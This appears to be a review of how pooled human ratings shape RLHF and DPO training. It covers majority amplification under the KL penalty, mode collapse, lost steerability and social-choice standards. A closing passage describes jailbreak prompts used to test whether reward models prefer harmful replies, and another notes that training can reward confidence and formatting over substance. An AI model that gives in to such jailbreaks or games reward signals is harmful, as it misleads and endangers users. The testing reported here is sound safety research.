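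These are real effects of the ratings, but they don't show that models adopted each group's outlook. DPO learns from which answer wins, and a group that gives every answer a higher score still ranks the answers in the same order. So the groups must also have differed in which answers they favoured, unless converting ratings into pairs turned leniency into a preference. GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness may also be closer to some groups' idea than to others'. Ali and colleagues repeated the training seven times but recruited raters only once, so a chance difference between two samples of raters could show up in all seven models.

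Agreement within each group was low too. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. With so much disagreement, the method of combining ratings mattered more than who had given them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating. This difference is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training only on answers that all raters agreed on reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but this method also had much less data because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers.

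A third approach changes the make-up of the rater pool. PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers and gave details about themselves. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that these people are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared two Llama models, one trained on ratings from all 1,394 PRISM raters with usable data and the other on ratings from a panel of 145. They chose the panel by a lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies, so that it matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education.

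Sana and colleagues evaluated the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. The panel's model beat the full pool's model in 61.8% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%). Both models started from the same base model and were trained with the same β for the same number of steps. The panel's model still changed more during training, so the researchers retrained it for fewer steps to match the size of the change. It still ranked first, and its lead over a model trained on 230 raters from PRISM's own representative US sample shrank only slightly.

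Demographics may still not be the main reason for the result. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on all the raters but gave more weight to those the lottery was more likely to pick. They prove that this weighting has the same training objective as the average over all possible panels. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% of comparisons. It should have done nearly as well as the panel's model if matching the US population were what mattered.

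Dataset size is another possible explanation. The panel supplied 5,737 preference pairs, the US sample 9,541 and the full pool 57,750, and the smaller datasets produced the higher-ranked models. Because the number of training steps was the same, training went through the panel's data about 20 times and the full pool's only twice. Matching the size of the change addresses part of this problem, but a panel of 145 raters chosen at random would be a more direct control. Also, only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The experiment is good evidence that choosing different raters changes the model, but weaker evidence that their demographics cause the change.

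Training a model can also reduce differences between groups of raters. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, researchers trained separate classifiers on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The classifiers agreed with one another more than the raters had, although their labels still reflected the raters' politics. The study used ordinary classification, not preference optimization.

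### Do labels record preferences at all?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a rater's label often doesn't record a real preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having an opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Other people form a view on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind. Two raters may also consistently apply different meanings of "helpful", with one rewarding information and the other emotional support.

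Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They compared ratings the same person had given to two very similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistencies in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

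The PRISM result is less damaging for preference optimization than it looks. PRISM raters scored each reply alongside its rivals, so the same greeting could deserve a lower score next to a better reply than next to a worse one. Training uses only the comparison, so it doesn't matter if a rater scores everything lower on a bad day. Small gaps between scores are more worrying. Sana and colleagues, for example, counted any difference in score as a preference, so an answer with 51 points beat one with 50.

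In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random noise alone would not push ratings in one direction. Here, counting every rater equally made the labels more permissive, which would affect what a model learns about safety from them.

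The consistent raters may still be wrong. A strict rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and so may look more reliable simply because of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so screening raters by those traits wouldn't work well. They did not train a model on the filtered labels, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve one.

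Preference optimization can pass on something that nobody values. Random errors mostly weaken what the model learns, but errors in the same direction accumulate as real preferences do. Lambert gives the example of prefix bias, in which an answer's opening words have too much influence on whether it wins. A model trained on such labels might learn to write good openings, although raters would not say they cared more about openings than about the rest of the answer. Such errors would be hard to find in InstructGPT's data, because most of its comparisons had only one rater.

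*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters under sustained stress, for instance because they also review disturbing material, may come to reward different answers. If a whole workforce shares the same conditions, its raters could shift together. The usual check of comparing raters would then miss the change, because they would still agree with one another. Nobody has yet tested this idea.

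## How can a slim majority of raters become near-unanimity in the model?

Standard preference optimization raises the raters' odds to a power rather than reproducing the split among them. With the penalty weights developers usually choose, that power is between 10 and 100, so a slim lead can become near-certainty even if the reward model is perfect and training works as designed.

### The two-answer case

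Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A, which argues for cancelling student debt, and 45% prefer answer B. The odds in favour of A are 55 to 45, or 1.22. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly has to score A slightly higher, and rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula shows how much higher:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of raters who prefer A. For 55%, the gap is 0.20.

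In the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, dividing A's probability by B's cancels Z and leaves the starting odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Putting in the gap from above gives

model's odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The table shows how often the model would give answer A when 55% of raters prefer it.

| Starting model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
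| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |

The model matches the raters only in the top left cell, where β is 1 and the starting odds are even. At β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds of 1.22 to the tenth power, which is 7.4.

The contributions to a model's final preference add up when measured in log-odds, though not in percentages. In the model that starts at 20% and ends at 65%, the starting lean against cancellation contributes −1.39. The raters' preference contributes 0.20 at β = 1, and lowering β to 0.1 multiplies that by ten, adding another 1.81. The total is 0.62, which corresponds to 65%. The raters determined that A would gain, but the low β supplied nine-tenths of the gain. Without its starting lean, the model would have ended at 88%.

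If 55% of raters had preferred B, the same model would have dropped from 20% to about 3%. Reversing the labels would therefore reverse the effect, as expected under content transmission, while raising β to 1 would remove most of it, as expected under procedural distortion. Both tests would be right, because the raters' preference determines the direction of the effect and β accounts for most of its size.

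β has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can be mild in one project and severe in another.

The majority may also be an accident of sampling. If a population is evenly divided and 100 of its members vote, one side gets at least 55 votes about 37% of the time. Training amplifies such a lead just as it would a real one.

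Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result for RLHF and DPO and give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. At 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A divided opposition makes the amplification worse. If the scores follow these shares and the starting model favors none of the options, β = 0.1 gives the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the model's answers. It would get 88% if a single rival had the other 45%.

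Trivial preferences grow in the same way. If 51% of raters prefer one of two synonyms, the model will use it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues see a possible example in academic writing, where words that ChatGPT overuses became far more common after its release. But we can't tell from word counts which stage of training caused the overuse.

### Is the KL penalty the cure or the cause?

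Researchers agree on the formula but not on what to blame for the result. Earlier work treated the KL penalty as the remedy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the loss of variety to reward maximization, which would reduce variety even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls the penalty an "obvious solution". Without the penalty, the 55% majority would become 100%.

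Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty for passing on the starting model's bias. Their main example is the 23% in the table, where β is 1 and the reward model is perfect, yet a model that started at 20% ends far below the raters' 55%. If it had started at 1%, it would end at 1.2%. They call the extreme form preference collapse and describe it as a disregard for minority opinions, but in this example the majority's preference is underrepresented. Replacing KL with other common measures of the distance between two models doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces the problem, but the objective's optimum is still wrong. A smaller β weakens the starting model's influence but exaggerates the raters' preference.

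To see how common extreme starting odds are, Xiao and colleagues had language models write two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. The starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because each additional token makes a text less probable. This evidence concerns individual texts rather than opinions. The model may often argue for cancelling student debt even if each answer that does so is very improbable, because thousands of different answers can make that argument.

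Slocum and colleagues also blame the penalty, but for a different reason. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. Cross-entropy is high when the tuned model gives answers that are unlikely under the starting model, and entropy measures the variety of the tuned model's answers. The penalty therefore discourages such unlikely answers and rewards variety, and β sets the strength of both. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from its starting point also lowers the reward for variety.

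In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the objective as a whole. The rewards, the starting model and β jointly define a target distribution, which is already one-sided with common settings. At β = 0.001, which they call commonly used, a reward lead of only 0.1 makes an answer more than 10^43 times as likely as a rival that was equally probable under the starting model. Better optimization would only bring the model closer to this target. They add that entropy regularization alone has the same problem if its weight is small.

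GX-Chen and colleagues add that weakening the penalty never helps a good but rare answer if its rival has the same reward. If the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two become equally likely at a single value of β. For the model that starts at 20%, this value is about 0.145. The model still mostly argues against cancellation above that value and mostly in favour below it.

These diagnoses are closer than they sound. The sharpening comes from maximizing reward with a penalty too light to offset it. The penalty itself can't be the cause, because removing it makes the sharpening worse. Slocum and colleagues object that developers can't strengthen the part of the penalty that protects variety without strengthening the rest. Xiao and colleagues describe a different problem, the inherited lean, which a heavier penalty makes worse.

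### Three repairs with three different targets

The proposed repairs reflect a deeper disagreement about what the model's answers should look like. The table applies each repair to the same case, in which 55% of raters prefer A, the starting model gives A 20% of the time, and β is 0.1.

| Method | How often the model gives A | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard objective | 65% | The raters, β and the starting model |
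| Matching term (Xiao and colleagues) | 55% | The raters alone |
| Separate weights, with the entropy weight at 1 (Slocum and colleagues) | 52% | The raters and, weakly, the starting model |
| Adjusted rewards (GX-Chen and colleagues) | 50% | Nothing, as long as both answers count as good |

Xiao and colleagues derived their repair by asking which penalty would make the model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They replaced the KL penalty with −log π(y), the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Averaged over the model's answers, this term is the entropy, so the repair keeps the part of the KL penalty that rewards variety and drops the part that pulls the model towards its starting point.

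The pull toward the starting model turned out to be necessary for readable text. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's text is, token by token, and lower values usually mean more natural writing. The small model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of about 2,344 with the new term, compared with 7 under the standard penalty. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the reward model scores them unreliably, so without the starting model's influence nothing rules them out. Their revised version applies the new term only to answers that the starting model finds reasonably likely and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. It brought the tuned models' preferences between pairs of answers 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's, depending on the model. However, the answers were more than twice as long, and their entropy was lower than under standard training,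 so matching preferences between pairs didn't make the output more varied.

Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α, and leave β to control the cross-entropy. The model's odds become the starting odds to the power β/α times the raters' odds to the power 1/α, so when α is 1, the raters' odds are multiplied in unchanged. Using versions of Mistral-7B, they compared this method with the usual way of getting more variety, raising the temperature, which makes each next token more random. When they asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor, it twice named her Amelia, and at a higher temperature one story broke down into fragments of code. Separate weights gave more variety at the same quality. On hard grade-school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, the method also beat ordinary DPO by 10%, because the model tried more approaches. On easier problems, ordinary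 DPO did best.

The best results came from values of α well below 1, so the most useful models still exaggerated the majority's preference. One possible reason, according to Slocum and colleagues, is that much of the disagreement among the raters in their dataset may be random error. When the dissenting votes are mistakes, amplifying the majority's preference removes noise. So whether the amplification is a fault depends partly on why the raters disagreed.

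GX-Chen and colleagues aim to make every answer above a quality threshold equally likely, rather than to match the raters. They raise the rewards of good but rare answers by just enough to do this. The method suits mathematics or drug design, where several solutions may be equally good. On a divisive question, it would make both answers equally likely if both passed the threshold, whatever the size of the majority. In a test on chatbot conversations, their models gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for standard methods, but a measure of variety in meaning showed no improvement.

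### Collapse beyond the formula

Real training can remove more variety than the exact solution requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to print either 1 or 2 and gave both numbers the same reward. The exact solution would have kept the starting ratio between them. But with ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up printing a single number, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting model almost never printed the other number, training must have added to the collapse.

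One explanation, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, is that such collapses come from the goal of maximizing average reward, not from a weak penalty or too little exploration. The paper's remedy gives rarer outcomes more weight.

Another possibility is that the model can't represent the ideal spread of answers and can only approximate it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* compares two approximations, one that gives varied answers and one that gives valid answers slightly more often. The varied one may be much closer to the starting model, but this advantage is fixed, while the other's advantage in validity is multiplied by 1/β. If β is small enough, the second approximation scores higher, however little variety it has.

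The type of penalty might matter too. Standard training uses reverse KL, which averages the KL divergence over the tuned model's answers, while forward KL averages it over the starting model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that both versions can have varied or one-sided solutions, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities. This contradicts many researchers' belief that reverse KL makes a model settle on a few answers and forward KL makes it cover all of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) disagrees with GX-Chen and colleagues, and argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL that could prevent collapse onto a few answers in training on tasks with checkable answers. The two papers' views may be compatible, because a result about the exact solution doesn't establish how a model behaves before training reaches it.

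### Training on one side of a value

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied β and the raters' disagreement in the same experiment. They used about 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural value. One question, for instance, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six values, including individualism, tolerance of uncertainty and acceptance of hierarchy. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested it on new questions, including questions about work and family, two topics they had left out of training. (They use β for what is 1/β here, so the values below are converted.)

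The RLHF experiment used Llama-3.1 and computed the objective exactly for the two options of each question, so it is unusually close to the two-answer case. When every label favoured the trained side, the models preferred that side on 52% of new questions at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02. The average before training was 50% because training was run in both directions.

The starting model's lean also affected the results roughly as the formula predicts. At β = 0.1, both copies trained on hierarchy still preferred to question authority, even though one copy's reward model favoured deference. That copy came to prefer deference only once β had fallen to 0.02.

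In other runs, the researchers flipped the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table gives the results for new questions. Its reward-model column is averaged over the six values, both directions and both kinds of new question.

| Labels favouring the trained side | Reward model prefers that side | Tuned model prefers it at β = 0.2 | Tuned model prefers it at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
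| 100% | About 97% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | About 96% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | About 67% | 47% | 70% |

A 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity, and most of the change had already happened in the reward model. Each training question had only one label, so the 75% majority existed only across questions. Because the flipped labels followed no pattern, the reward model learned only that the trained side is usually preferred, and it applied this to almost every new question. In this case, that generalization turned a majority into near-unanimity before β had any influence.

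The 55% majority grew only to 70%, which Dierking and colleagues attribute to the reward model's small preferences. The median gap between the two answers' scores was at most 0.01. But at β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, enough to decide almost any question. The tuned model's 70% is close to the reward model's 67%, so a more likely explanation is that the reward model favoured the minority's side on a third of the questions and the tuned model followed it.

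The experiment doesn't directly test whether a 55% vote on a single question becomes 88% or 98%. It counts the questions on which one answer is more likely than the other, so an answer the model gives 51% of the time counts the same as one it gives 99% of the time. Each setting had only one training run per value and direction. In most of the RLHF runs, the models gave less than 40% of their probability to the two answer letters, so the researchers were often comparing two unlikely replies. But when the models answered in their own words, they also moved further towards the trained side as β fell, from 4.4 at β = 0.2 to 6.2 at β = 0.001 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

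### Losing the other side

A one-sided default would matter less if users could easily override it, so Dierking and colleagues also told the models which side to take. They counted a question as a success only if the model took each side when told to. Before training, Llama-3.1 succeeded on 88% of new questions. After three passes of SFT on one side's answers, it succeeded on 0.9% and chose the trained side almost every time, whatever the instruction.

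The models could mostly no longer identify which answer belonged to which side. When the researchers described a value and asked which of two answers expressed it, the rate of correct choices in both directions fell from 76% to 11%. Models much less often identified the right answer but refused to follow an instruction.

Nothing in the labels called for ignoring such requests, so this loss is a side effect of training on one side's answers. The most complete loss came from SFT, so the effect isn't unique to preference optimization. With DPO, the size of the loss depended heavily on the penalty weight, β. GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the trained side by default at every β tested, but it followed instructions in both directions on more than 80% of questions at β = 2 and on fewer than 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a strong default and still argue the other side well.

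The loss of steerability was also milder in free text. When asked to argue for the side it had been trained against, the SFT-trained Llama scored 5.1 on the seven-point scale, down from 6.3 but still on the requested side of neutral. After RLHF, the loss in free text depended on how long training lasted, not on how small β was. The models trained with β = 0.1 ended up less steerable than those trained with β = 0.001, so sharpening alone can't explain the loss.

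Much of the damage was reversible. The researchers trained the SFT-trained models further, only on recognizing which answer expressed which value. Success at following instructions rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the models still favoured the trained side on 90% of questions by default. But one model's default preference for the trained side fell to 35%, and another model gave a valid free-text answer only 21% of the time. The recognition questions were also worded like the instructions, so part of the recovery may come from practice with similar prompts.

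A smaller test with Pew survey questions casts some doubt on the link between recognition and steering. After SFT on the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, the models followed instructions on 31% of political questions, down from 46%, even though their recognition had improved from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised instruction-following from 31% to 66%.

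This training leaves the one-sided default in place. To change it, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers choose how often each view should appear and penalize the model for departing from those shares. They prove that the ideal solution changes only how often the model expresses each view, not which answers it uses to express it. In two preliminary runs, a Llama model learned to favour one side of a rewarded value while its answers on another value moved closer to the chosen mix. Unlike the matching term, this method doesn't take the mix from the raters, so a developer could preserve a 55% majority or replace it with any other split.

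## By what standard is a change a distortion?

Experiments can show that a small β or a pooling rule caused an effect. Calling the effect a distortion also implies that training should have produced some other result. For many tasks the correct result is clear. *Against Coercion* (2026) contrasts tasks such as calculation, where objective criteria decide whether a model has succeeded, with questions such as whether to legalize euthanasia, where people have no agreed list of values for a model to learn. When raters disagree about euthanasia, their votes record the disagreement without settling it, so the developer has to bring in a standard from outside the data.

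### Three standards for one vote

Suppose 100 people will all get the same answer, A or B. Compared with B, answer A makes 55 of them better off by 1 unit each and the other 45 worse off by 3 units each. Everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, so A wins by 55 to 45.

Under majority rule, a model should always give A. Under proportional representation, it should give A 55% of the time. Under the average-welfare standard, which weighs gains against losses, it should always give B, because A brings gains of 55 units and losses of 135.

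Starting from an even split, standard preference optimization with β = 0.1 would make the model give A 88% of the time. That is 12 points too low under majority rule and 33 points too high under proportional representation. Under average welfare, A is the wrong answer, so the model would be wrong 88% of the time. Common complaints about RLHF therefore hold under some standards but not others.

| Standard | Correct result | "It turns a slim majority into near-certainty" | "It ignores how strongly people feel" | "It keeps the starting model's lean" |
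|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Always A | Not a fault | Not a fault | A fault if the lean is towards B |
| Proportional representation | A 55% of the time | A fault | Not a fault | A fault if it moves the share away from 55% |
| Average welfare | Always B | A fault only because A is the wrong answer | A fault | A fault if the lean is towards A |

A change that improves a model by one standard can make it worse by another. The matching term, which makes a model reproduce the raters' shares, is exactly right under proportional representation but makes the model worse under majority rule. Under average welfare, it cuts the expected loss from 0.70 units per person to 0.44, but always giving B would cut it to zero.

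Majority rule counts every vote equally and gives a definite answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that near a tie a tiny change of opinion reverses the result. They propose that an answer's probability should be at least some fraction of the share of raters who like it best.

The purest form of proportional representation is to pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite answer. With three or more answers, no method can reproduce this from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, the comparisons come out the same, but B is the favourite of half the raters. Kim and colleagues therefore work out what share of raters could favour each answer, given the comparisons,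 and settle for approximate proportionality.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses average welfare as its standard. It justifies this choice with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rational choice. This standard requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and a simple vote doesn't measure the size of either. If the 45 had lost 0.1 units each instead of 3, the vote would have been the same, but A would have been the better answer.

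### Reward learning as a voting rule

Developers rarely state a standard, but fitting one reward model to many raters amounts to using a particular voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or instructions. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, ordinary reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes an answer wins against the other answers.

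The Borda count gives the same winner as majority rule when there are only two answers, but adding a third can change that. Suppose A argues for cancelling student debt, B argues against it, and C is a clumsier version of B. The 55 supporters of cancellation rank them A, B, C. The 45 opponents rank them B, C, A, because they prefer even a clumsy argument against cancellation to a good one in favour.

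| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats each rival head to head, yet the reward model scores B highest because B wins every vote against C. If C were a clumsy version of A instead, A's Borda count would be 77.5% and B's only 45%. The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the choice of candidate answers determines whether the reward model scores A or B highest.

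Raters could also exploit the rule. If A's 55 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 45% and A would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that real raters would have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Reward learning follows the majority, so the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college. Mentioning the grant would give higher average welfare. The researchers don't treat maximising average welfare as always safe, however, because it can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

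### How much do votes reveal about strength of feeling?

So far, everyone has always voted for the answer that suits them. Real choices are noisier, and the noise contains information about how much people care. Suppose each person in the 55-to-45 example chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their gains and losses as scores. Those who gain 1 unit from A choose it 73% of the time, while those who lose 3 choose it only 5% of the time. A then wins 42% of the votes, so reward learning favours B, which also has the higher average welfare.

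Once a loss is large, the votes carry little information about its size. Nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time, so a loss of 30 changes the votes barely more than a loss of 3. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% gain 1 unit from an answer and 30% lose far more. The answer wins at least 51% of the votes however large the loss, so RLHF favours it.

Majority rule and average welfare agree when opinions are symmetric, meaning that people's utilities spread evenly above and below the average. Aouad and colleagues use this to design a different training objective, which counts only whether the reward model ranks each pair as the rater did. When they tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without assuming symmetry, the reward model's disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

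### How far can RLHF fall below the best average?

A separate line of research examines how badly RLHF can do by the average-welfare standard, borrowing the word "distortion" from voting theory. As *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) explains, a voting rule uses people's rankings of the candidates but not how much they care, and its distortion measures how much worse its winner can be than the best candidate. Gölz and colleagues' worst-case ratio applies the same idea to language models. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could have been twice as well off on average.

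In Gölz and colleagues' model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry rule applied to their own utilities. The parameter s measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (They call it β, but it isn't the weight of the KL penalty.) At s = 4.6, a user picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable, because different populations can produce identical votes. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, or 2.34 at s = 4.6, even with unlimited data. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix can beat in a vote, achieves this minimum. RLHF without a KL limit can do worse, although its distortion at s = 4.6 is at most about 5.5. With a KL limit, which keeps the model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can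 grow exponentially with s.

The proof uses three answers, which might be called popular, decent and niche. Nearly everyone loves the popular answer, likes the decent one a little and gets nothing from the niche one. A tiny minority wants only the niche answer. Almost all comparisons involve the popular answer, which nearly always wins. If s = 10 and the minority is 3 in 10,000, the niche answer beats the popular one about 3.5 times in 10,000, compared with 2.7 times for the decent answer. The reward model therefore scores the niche answer above the decent one.

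This would do no harm if the model could give the popular answer, but the starting model almost never gives it and the KL limit prevents much change. Training can only shift probability between the other two answers, and it shifts nearly all of it to the niche one, even though the decent one would have been more than 300 times as good on average. The gap depends heavily on s. At s = 4.6, with a minority of 5%, the decent answer is only about four times as good.

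In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model gives, and isn't inherent in RLHF. They also clip the rewards, which limits how extreme a score can be. B is an upper bound on the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. For a representative range of KL penalties, the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to s × B. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to s, which is the best any method can do, apart from a constant factor.

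The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues use unclipped rewards and allow any mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model produces. Their worst case depends on an answer that dominates the comparisons but almost never comes from the starting model, and they left open what happens when the two sets of answers match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. Which result is more relevant to a real model depends on where its comparisons came from. A developer who asks raters to compare the starting model's own answers is close to the favourable case. Olmo 3's developers drew many of their answers from 23 open models, so their data may be further from it. Since both papers study worst cases, neither shows how much the users of a real chatbot lose.

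Some groups can also lose out even when the average result is good. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate votes. Learning one mix for everybody raised average satisfaction compared with serving a coffee at random, but lowered it for several subgroups. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under a method that could serve different mixes to different groups.

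Personalization would also resolve the original dilemma, because the three standards conflict only when everyone has to get the same answer. If the 55 people got A and the 45 got B, everyone would have the answer they prefer. That is fine for coffee, but on student debt it could mean telling each side what it already believes.

### Is pooling itself unfair?

Majority rule, proportional representation and average welfare are standards for what the model ends up doing. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue that the training procedure can be unfair in itself. They define procedural fairness as preserving distinct preferences while training the reward model. In their view, a single pooled reward violates this standard because a group's influence then depends on its share of the data.

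To test the idea, they simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, one preferring concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. A single reward model agreed with 46.9% of test choices overall, with group figures ranging from 40.3% to 56.2%. The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the feedback into three clusters, without giving it the true groups, and trained a separate reward model on each. Agreement rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

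The experiment supports only part of the argument. It suggests that one score fits conflicting tastes badly, but it can't show a majority crowding out a minority because the three simulated groups were the same size. The pooled model also did worse than a coin flip, which suggests it was a weak baseline. Both methods used logistic regression, a very simple kind of reward model, and the researchers did not train a language model with the rewards.

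The principle is also open to dispute, since a supporter of majority rule would say that larger groups should have more influence. Separate reward models postpone the hardest decision, because a developer who can give only one answer still needs a rule for combining the groups' scores.

### When developers want a sharpened majority

Suppose 80% of raters correctly choose Canberra as the capital of Australia and 20% choose Sydney. A model that gave each answer as often as raters chose it would be wrong one time in five. The votes are evidence about a fact, not interests for the developer to balance, so training the model to answer Canberra almost always makes it more accurate than its raters. Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result about voting, explains why. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 84% of the time.

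Varying answers for the sake of variety increases distortion on such questions. In a second experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Picking an explanation at random gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for NLHF, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

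The case for sharpening depends on raters making different mistakes. If 55% of raters believe the same myth, sharpening will make the model repeat it almost every time. *Against Coercion* argues that raters often struggle to judge complex arguments, so training rewards confidence and superficial formatting.

Developers usually don't want a model to represent a minority of raters at all on safety questions. If 20% of raters would accept instructions for building a weapon, a model that gave those instructions 20% of the time would be a failure. Gans (2026) argues more generally, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, that RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people need. He argues that when objectives are uncertain or conflict, concentrating the model on one of them makes it less useful for the others.

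Pooling judgments can weaken a safety objective even when the developer has a clear one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs of replies for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful reply above a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both kinds of judgment. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

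Their remedy was a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each reply. When they judged replies by the bottom of that range, the harmful reply won only 13.4% of the time, and the model recognized helpful answers almost as well as before. This method penalizes a reply that scores badly on either objective, even if it scores well on the other, so it works more like a veto than a sharpened majority.

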